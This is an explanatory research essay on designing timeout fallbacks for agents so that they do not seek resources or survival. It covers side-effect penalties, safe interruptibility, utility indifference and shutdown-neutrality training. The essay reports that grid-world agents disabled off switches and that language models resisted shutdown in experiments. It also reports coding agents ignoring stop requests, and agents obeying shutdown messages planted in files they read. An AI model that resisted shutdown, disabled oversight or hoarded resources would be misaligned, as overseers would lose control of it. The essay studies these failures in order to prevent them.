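The penalty for pausing can fail to prevent stalling when the agent expects to lose whatever it does. With a discount factor of 0.97, a penalty of 0.1 points per step forever adds up to 0.1/0.03, or about 3.3 points. If losing takes away 10 points at once, an agent that can pause will pause forever. The penalty would have to exceed 0.3 points per step to make pausing forever worse than losing.

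Short lookahead makes this worse. A planner that looks ten steps ahead and assigns no value to the states where its search stops counts at most ten charges for waiting, or 1 point in total at 0.1 per step. It would accept the immediate loss of 10 points only if the charge were more than 1 point per step. A charge that high would also make it rush decisions that need more thought.

Discounting does not help here either. It discourages delay when a reward lies ahead, but it makes a loss count for less the longer the agent can put it off. At a discount factor of 0.97 per step, a loss of 10 points counts as 7.4 if it is ten steps away and 5.4 if it is twenty.

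Finally, the penalty has to keep growing during the timeout. If the software counts the agent's moves, or frames of a game that the agent can pause, stalling adds no penalty, however high the rate is. In Sokoban, the agent received a penalty for every step of its pacing, and still paced where the extra time to think was worth more than the penalty.

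## Designing defaults that do not seek resources or survival

Penalizing an agent for delay can reduce stalling, but the agent will still sometimes run out of time, and the designer has to choose what it does then. A good fallback keeps people safe without making energy, time or continued operation valuable in themselves. The failures described so far suggest five conditions for such a fallback, which are a synthesis rather than an established standard.

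1. The fallback does not rank actions by the task's cached values.
2. It has fixed limits on the energy, space and time it may use.
3. It ends in a state where people can take over the machine or switch it off.
4. It gives the agent no credit for staying in operation.
5. The agent gains nothing by triggering it.

If the incumbent, the best plan found so far, reaches the goal, it doesn't depend on cached values, because there is nothing after the end of the plan to estimate. Other fallbacks are worse in this respect.

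| Fallback | Where it falls short |
|---|---|
| A robot charges because its cached value for charge is high | It ranks actions by a cached value, and nothing limits the charging |
| A cart holds its last speed | It can use any amount of space and does not end in a stop |
| A game-playing program pauses | The pause has no time limit and gives the program more time to search |
| A robotaxi stops in its lane until a remote assistant replies | It can block the road for as long as the assistants are busy |
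| A robot brakes to a stop in a clear spot and reports | Nothing, if the wait has a limit and brings the robot no advantage |

When a recoverable machine reaches its safe set, people may still be unable to control it. Kim and colleagues require only that the backup policy can keep the machine in its terminal set, and a robot parked behind a locked door with no radio link could meet that requirement. A fallback can also meet all five conditions and still be unsafe. For example, a two-legged robot that cuts its own power at every timeout meets them but may fall on someone.

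### Doing nothing as a baseline

Doing nothing is the obvious candidate for a default that does not seek resources or survival. Researchers have examined this idea closely in work on side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase while crossing a room. They reduce the agent's reward by a penalty that depends on how much its actions change the world compared with a baseline, usually what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

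Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure the change by what the agent can still reach. Let R(x; s) be 1 if the agent is already in state s, 0 if it can never get there from x, and something in between if it needs several steps. If x is the current state, b is the baseline state and there are n states in total, the penalty is

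(1/n) × Σ max(R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0)

where the sum runs over all states s. Only losses count, so an agent that opens up new possibilities has no penalty.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the states with a set of auxiliary reward functions and call the method *attainable utility preservation*. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total reward that the agent could collect under the i-th function after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

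penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent receives

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where R is the reward for the task and λ sets how cautious the agent is. The auxiliary functions don't have to describe anything people care about. In small grid worlds, five random ones were enough to make the agent careful.

The choice of baseline affects what the agent does. If the baseline is the starting state, an agent in a sushi restaurant takes a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating the dish is an irreversible change. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt saves it, then puts it back on the belt to break. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step avoids both problems.

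These penalties can also affect whether an agent accepts shutdown. If people will switch an agent off unless it disables the switch, disabling it increases what the agent can achieve, so a penalty that counts only losses does not discourage this. In tests by Turner and colleagues, agents with such penalties disabled the switch, while agents using the full method, which counts both gains and losses, did not.

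Even the full method misses almost all of the effect of avoiding shutdown if it doesn't look far enough ahead. For example, suppose an auxiliary reward gives 1 per step for being switched on, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the off switch now is worth 250. Doing nothing for one step and disabling it on the next is worth 249, so the penalty is only 1. If the comparison continues until the agent that does nothing is off, the penalty is 250.

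The method's penalty, which is meant to make the agent cautious, can also give it a reason to stay in operation. When reaching the goal ends the episode, every auxiliary value drops to zero, so the agent receives 1 − λ instead of 1 for finishing. With λ above 1, the agent never finished.

All of this assumes that doing nothing is harmless. Krakovna and colleagues point out that on a winding road, a car that does nothing will crash. A penalty measured against doing nothing would not apply to coffee spilled inside the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway.

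The problem is worse when the penalty counts increases in auxiliary value as well as decreases. Suppose the car is at the last point where it can still steer round a bend. Its auxiliary values add up to 10 if it steers and to 0.5 if it does nothing and crashes. The difference is 9.5, and dividing it by the do-nothing total of 0.5 gives a scaled penalty of 19. With λ at 0.67, the default in *Conservative Agency*, steering loses the agent about 12.7 points. Reaching the goal earns only 1 point, so the agent would score higher by crashing. A different scale would change these figures, but steering would still count as a large disturbance.

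Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better baseline, such as following the road, but say it is hard to define one without referring to the task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) lets the designer choose a separate baseline action for each state, and the agent takes that action whenever it scores as well as the alternatives. For a moving vehicle, a natural choice would be the command from a verified backup policy. Engineers would then have already done the difficult work of defining the baseline when they designed the backup.

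### Interruptions that the agent does not learn around

An agent that learns from experience can also learn to avoid its fallback. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies this problem for interruptions by people. In its example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 points for sorting a box indoors and 1 point for carrying one in from outside. It rains half of the time, and someone has to switch the robot off and carry it in. This lowers the average reward for outdoor work to about 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside, even though nobody meant to change its task.

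Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change of the robot's own policy, not as an event in the world. Whether this works depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both keep a table of values Q(s, a). After action a in state s earns a reward r and leads to state s′, each moves the entry towards a target:

- Q-learning uses r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) among all actions a′.
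- Sarsa uses r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the robot carried out next.

If a person forces the robot to stop in s′, Sarsa's target includes the low value of stopping, which reduces the value of the step that led there. Q-learning's target uses the value of the best available action, so going outside keeps the value it would have if nobody ever intervened. Sarsa also becomes safe with a small change, which is to sample the next action in its target from the robot's own policy, even if the robot was forced to take a different action. The proofs require that the robot still tries every action often enough, so the chance that an interruption takes effect must stay below 1 during learning and rise towards it gradually.

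The difference depends on which next action the update assumes. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that the reason isn't that Q-learning is "off-policy", meaning it can learn about a policy other than the one it follows. The repaired version of Sarsa ignores interruptions even though it is on-policy. Methods that just search for the policy with the highest total reward learn to work around interruptions as thoroughly as they can.

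Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms in two small worlds. In one, the agent could disable an off switch. In the other, it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions went wrong.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, next action drawn from its own policy | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, next action as carried out | Yes | No |
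| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

A sensible agent would neither tamper with the switch nor drink the whisky. The algorithms that leave the switch alone do so because they ignore anything that replaces their chosen actions, and they drink the whisky for the same reason.

A timeout can replace an agent's action, just as a human interruption can, but training the agent to treat the two alike can cause problems. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for a delivery by a short route and 8 by a detour. The short route crosses a busy lane, where the robot's planner times out half of the time and the robot crashes and earns nothing, so the route is worth 5 points on average. If Q-learning treats the timeouts as interruptions and ignores their effects, it values the route at 10 and sends the robot into the lane. Now suppose the planner is always on time, but a guard stops the robot on the short route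 half of the time. The route is again worth 5 points on average, but a robot that learns to take the detour has learned to evade the guard.

The agent should therefore learn from its own lateness but not from a person's decision to stop it. Riemer and colleagues' model already treats the default policy as part of the world. Langlois and Everitt explain that a designer can get the same effect with Q-learning by having the software record the action the agent chose, not the one that replaced it. If the agent has not chosen an action when time runs out, the software could record "keep thinking". This method works only if the replacement depends on the state and the chosen action, not on the agent's policy as a whole.

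Timeouts differ from interruptions in two further ways. An agent can cause a timeout by thinking for longer, whereas Orseau and Armstrong's interruptions depend only on the situation. Timeouts are also often foreseeable. Orseau and Armstrong do not resolve how to handle scheduled interruptions, such as a shutdown at 2 a.m. every day, which an agent should prepare for without resisting. A robot that knows its planner will be slow at the next junction needs the same ability, so that it can wait somewhere harmless. Orseau and Armstrong also do not resolve whether all algorithms can be made safely interruptible, and they name policy search as a doubtful case. The usual reinforcement learning methods for language models are forms of policy search.

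### Compensation for being switched off

*Utility indifference*, an idea that Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, changes the reward instead of the learning rule. When people switch the agent off or change its task, it receives a compensation of

C = V(old task) − V(new task)

where V is the reward it expects from then on. A robot that expects 20 points from a delivery and none after shutdown receives 20 for shutting down, so it has no reason to prevent it.

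The correction also stops an agent from exploiting a change it expects. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) describes a robot that first hands out wristbands and later serves drinks to whoever is wearing one. Without the correction, the robot earns the most reward by giving everyone a wristband, because it can then serve more drinks. It gives wristbands only to people who look old enough when the correction is applied.

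*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive correction that gives the agent the reward it would expect once it has reached a place where people can press the button. If that reward is 20 points and going around the place is worth 21, the agent goes around it. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) adds a second correction, which stops the agent from counting in advance any reward it could get after the button press. With this addition, the agent in a small simulated world did not try to influence when people pressed the button.

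According to *Human Control* (2023), even a correct version of utility indifference gives the agent no reason to be ready to follow a shutdown instruction. It only removes the incentive to influence the instruction. An improved version, causal indifference, does make the agent prepare, but it doesn't make the agent keep people properly informed. A machine that is supposed to stop and report would need a separate reason to report accurately.

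Compensating an agent for timeouts to make it indifferent to them works poorly, because the agent can time out whenever it likes. Suppose a delivery earns 20 points and each of the three moves it takes subtracts 0.5, so delivering is worth 18.5. If a timeout earns 20 points, the robot does better by timing out. If a timeout earns exactly 18.5, the robot has no reason to prefer delivering, which is hardly better. Compensation suits rare decisions made by a person.

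### Training agents to accept shutdown

A newer approach tries to remove the agent's preference for a longer life. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed that an agent should have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. It should try to do well in a short run and in a long run, but not try to turn one into the other. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, explains how Cullen and colleagues trained agents to behave this way in grid worlds with coins and a button that lengthens the game. They use two measures. If p(l) is the probability that the game has length l, then

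Neutrality = −Σ p(l) log₂ p(l)

Usefulness = Σ p(l) × (coins collected at length l) / (most coins possible at length l)

The sums run over all possible lengths, and the coins are expected numbers. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

Thorstad's main criticism is that an agent can score high on this measure of usefulness and still perform poorly. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game and two in a long one. An ordinary agent always presses the button and collects two. A fully neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 1.5. Both have a usefulness of 1. If the long game offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would still press only half the time. Thorstad calls this loss a "safety tax" and notes that Cullen and colleagues are aware of the problem.

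Neutrality would not fix the robot at the charger either, at least if the robot's shift ends when it delivers. Delivering at once and charging first would then lead to shifts of different lengths, and a neutral robot would have no preference between them. In many cases it would deliberately waste time, which neutrality is not meant to prevent. Its purpose is to remove a reason to resist shutdown.

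Whether such training is worth its drawbacks depends on how strongly agents resist shutdown without it. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 language models solved maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of cases. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply or why the shutdown was happening. Thorstad concludes that much of the resistance came from unclear instructions, and that none of these tasks involved serious harm.

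More recent evidence supports part of this. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded work sessions of coding agents and gave the agents a way to check that a request was genuine. Across 63,000 tests of seven models, the agents failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on each set, but Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7% on one. In the sessions with real developers, about 61% of the failures came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine.

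When agents could not check who had sent a request, many more ignored it. Some also stopped when they shouldn't have. Biyani and colleagues hid shutdown messages in files that the agents read during their work, and Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32. A fallback state that lets people switch off the machine therefore needs a way to check who is allowed to do so, or anyone who can write to a file can trigger it.

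### Two repairs for the robot at the charger

In the original charger example, the robot had 40% charge and a delivery three moves away that needed only 3%, but a leaf value of 0.1 points per percentage point of charge kept it at the charger. One fix is to count charge only up to what the remaining task needs.

The obvious way to do this fails. At the charger the robot needs 3%, which gives a leaf value of 0.3. After one move it needs only 2%, so the leaf value falls to 0.2 and the robot still prefers to stay. It works better to subtract points for a shortfall:

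−0.1 × max(charge needed − charge left, 0)

The table shows the choices of a robot that looks one step ahead.

| First step | Original leaf value | Charge counted up to the current need | Shortfall only | Shortfall only, starting with 2% charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Stand still | 4 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Move towards the delivery | 3.9 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.1 |

At 2% charge, the robot correctly recharges. At 40%, charge no longer matters, but all the options have equal value, as they did when the leaf value was zero. The robot wanders if the software breaks ties at random, and never leaves if it breaks them in favour of standing still, as a cautious designer might prefer.

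A better tie-breaker is the map distance to the delivery point. The robot then sets off at once and arrives in three moves. This distance is also a cached estimate, and it can lead the robot into a dead end unless the robot corrects the estimate along the way. But it concerns the goal, not a resource, and it stops influencing the robot's movement once the robot has arrived.

This repair still ranks actions by a cached value, so it does not meet the first of the five conditions. It limits the damage by giving no value to charge beyond what the task needs. That requires an estimate of the need, which a planner short on time may not be able to calculate. The robot gets stranded if the estimate is too low, and it goes back to hoarding charge if the designer sets the estimate to a full battery to be safe.

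The other fix is to ignore the leaf values at a timeout. If the planner has not found a complete delivery plan in time, the robot stands still and reports this to a person. At a planning depth of 1 or 2, the robot no longer charges for no reason, but it also delivers nothing until someone helps. It may also block the charger for other robots.

Someone has to read the reports, and a large fleet can produce a lot of them. If each of 200 robots needs help once an hour and each case takes three minutes, that is 600 minutes of work per hour, enough to keep ten people busy. A sudden problem that affects the whole fleet would require far more people, as the San Francisco power cut showed.

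Designers also have to decide whether the planner keeps computing while the robot waits. If it does, it may find the delivery plan within seconds and need no help, but it may also learn to stall, like the robot in the doorway. If the software discards the unfinished computation, the robot gains nothing by stalling, but a planner that always needs slightly more time than its limit will never finish. A reasonable compromise would be to let the planner continue only where the robot is in nobody's way, and to limit the number of these waits per delivery.

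The two repairs can work together. The robot could use shortfall values while it has time to compare several plans, and stop and report after repeated timeouts.

### Machines that have to keep going

A warehouse robot can simply stop because the floor holds it up. A drone above a crowd has to keep its motors running, and a spacecraft in safe mode has to keep its batteries charged. Such machines have to keep themselves working to protect people or the mission. They have no neutral default, and a rule against valuing energy or continued operation would seem to forbid the only safe behaviour.

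The rule does not have to go that far, because protection that is only a means to a task can stop once the task's needs are met. A drone, for example, needs enough charge to reach a landing place and enough time to land there. Once it has both, it has no reason to seek more charge. Tsai and Hariri's monitor treats fuel this way. In the charger example, by contrast, the robot's original leaf value kept rising after the robot had all the charge it could use.

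In practice, that stopping point can be hard to find. Suppose the charge a drone needs to get home is normally distributed, with a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points because of the wind. If the designer requires 99% certainty, the drone can stop charging at about 42%. A drone that instead maximises its chance of getting home has a reason to charge to 100%, since each further point makes success slightly more certain. The designer therefore has to limit the certainty required as well as the goal.

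"As much as the remaining task needs" sets no limit for a spacecraft on an open-ended mission, which should operate for as long as possible. Engineers could set the limit by time instead, for example enough power to last until the spacecraft has had several more chances to contact Earth. It then protects itself so that people can decide what happens next, and does not have to judge how long its mission should continue.

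The hardest case is probably a shutdown command that would cause harm. If a pilot tells a drone to cut its motors above a crowd, the drone should arguably land first. A rule allowing this would let the drone resist shutdown for a short time. A designer can limit the delay to the time the drone needs to reach the nearest clear spot, with a maximum of perhaps a minute. But someone still has to decide who may override the delay, and a drone with a faulty map might fly past several good landing places while following the rule correctly.

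### Varying the time to think

Whether a fallback carries a drive is a question about behaviour, and an experiment could answer it by keeping the task fixed and varying only the computing budget. For the delivery robot, the budget could be the planning depth or the number of simulations per step. The map, reward, leaf values and starting charge would stay the same. Each measurement should come from a situation in which the behaviour cannot help the task:

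- The robot starts with more charge than it needs, and the researchers record how much more it takes.
- The planner already holds a complete and correct plan, and they count the steps the robot waits before following it.
- The robot has finished its delivery, and they record how often it accepts a request to switch off.

A planner with less time makes more mistakes of every kind, so the experiment needs a comparison, which could be a useless object placed as far away as the charger. If the robot visits both more often as its thinking time shrinks, it is probably choosing badly. If it visits only the charger more often, its fallback favours charge. Repeating the test without the leaf value for charge would show whether that value causes the extra visits. The clock must also keep running while the robot computes.

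According to the earlier arithmetic, the robot with the original leaf value should charge needlessly at depths 1 and 2 but not at depth 3. In the hall example, where the choice came before the task was finished, the agent chose shutdown in 10% of cases with full lookahead and 18% with one-step lookahead and a cached value. Researchers would need roughly 300 independent trials at each budget to detect a difference of that size reliably.

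Researchers testing language models should also vary the token limit separately from what they tell the model about it. A shorter limit reduces how much the model can compute, but telling the model about the limit changes its instructions. Some models should have few tokens without being told so, and others should have plenty but be told they are about to run out.

None of the studies named so far included this test. The real-time game experiments varied the time limit but measured success, not resource gathering or acceptance of shutdown. The Sokoban experiments come closer to testing for delay, since extra thinking time removed most of the early pacing, but more time was still useful on many of those levels.

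*ShutdownMod* is the closest work on shutdown. One of its six messages said that the agent had used 95% of its token budget and had to stop immediately. When agents could verify requests, this message produced the most non-compliance on one of the three task sets, at 1.5%. When they could not, agents given this message failed to stop in 20.6% of cases on that set and 31.1% on another, again more than for any other message. In response to one such message, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

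Biyani and colleagues changed only what the agents were told, not how much they could compute. The agents also had unfinished work, so continuing could still help with the task. The results suggest that telling an agent its budget is shrinking can make it hurry when it should stop, but they don't show that having less time to think makes it value staying in operation.
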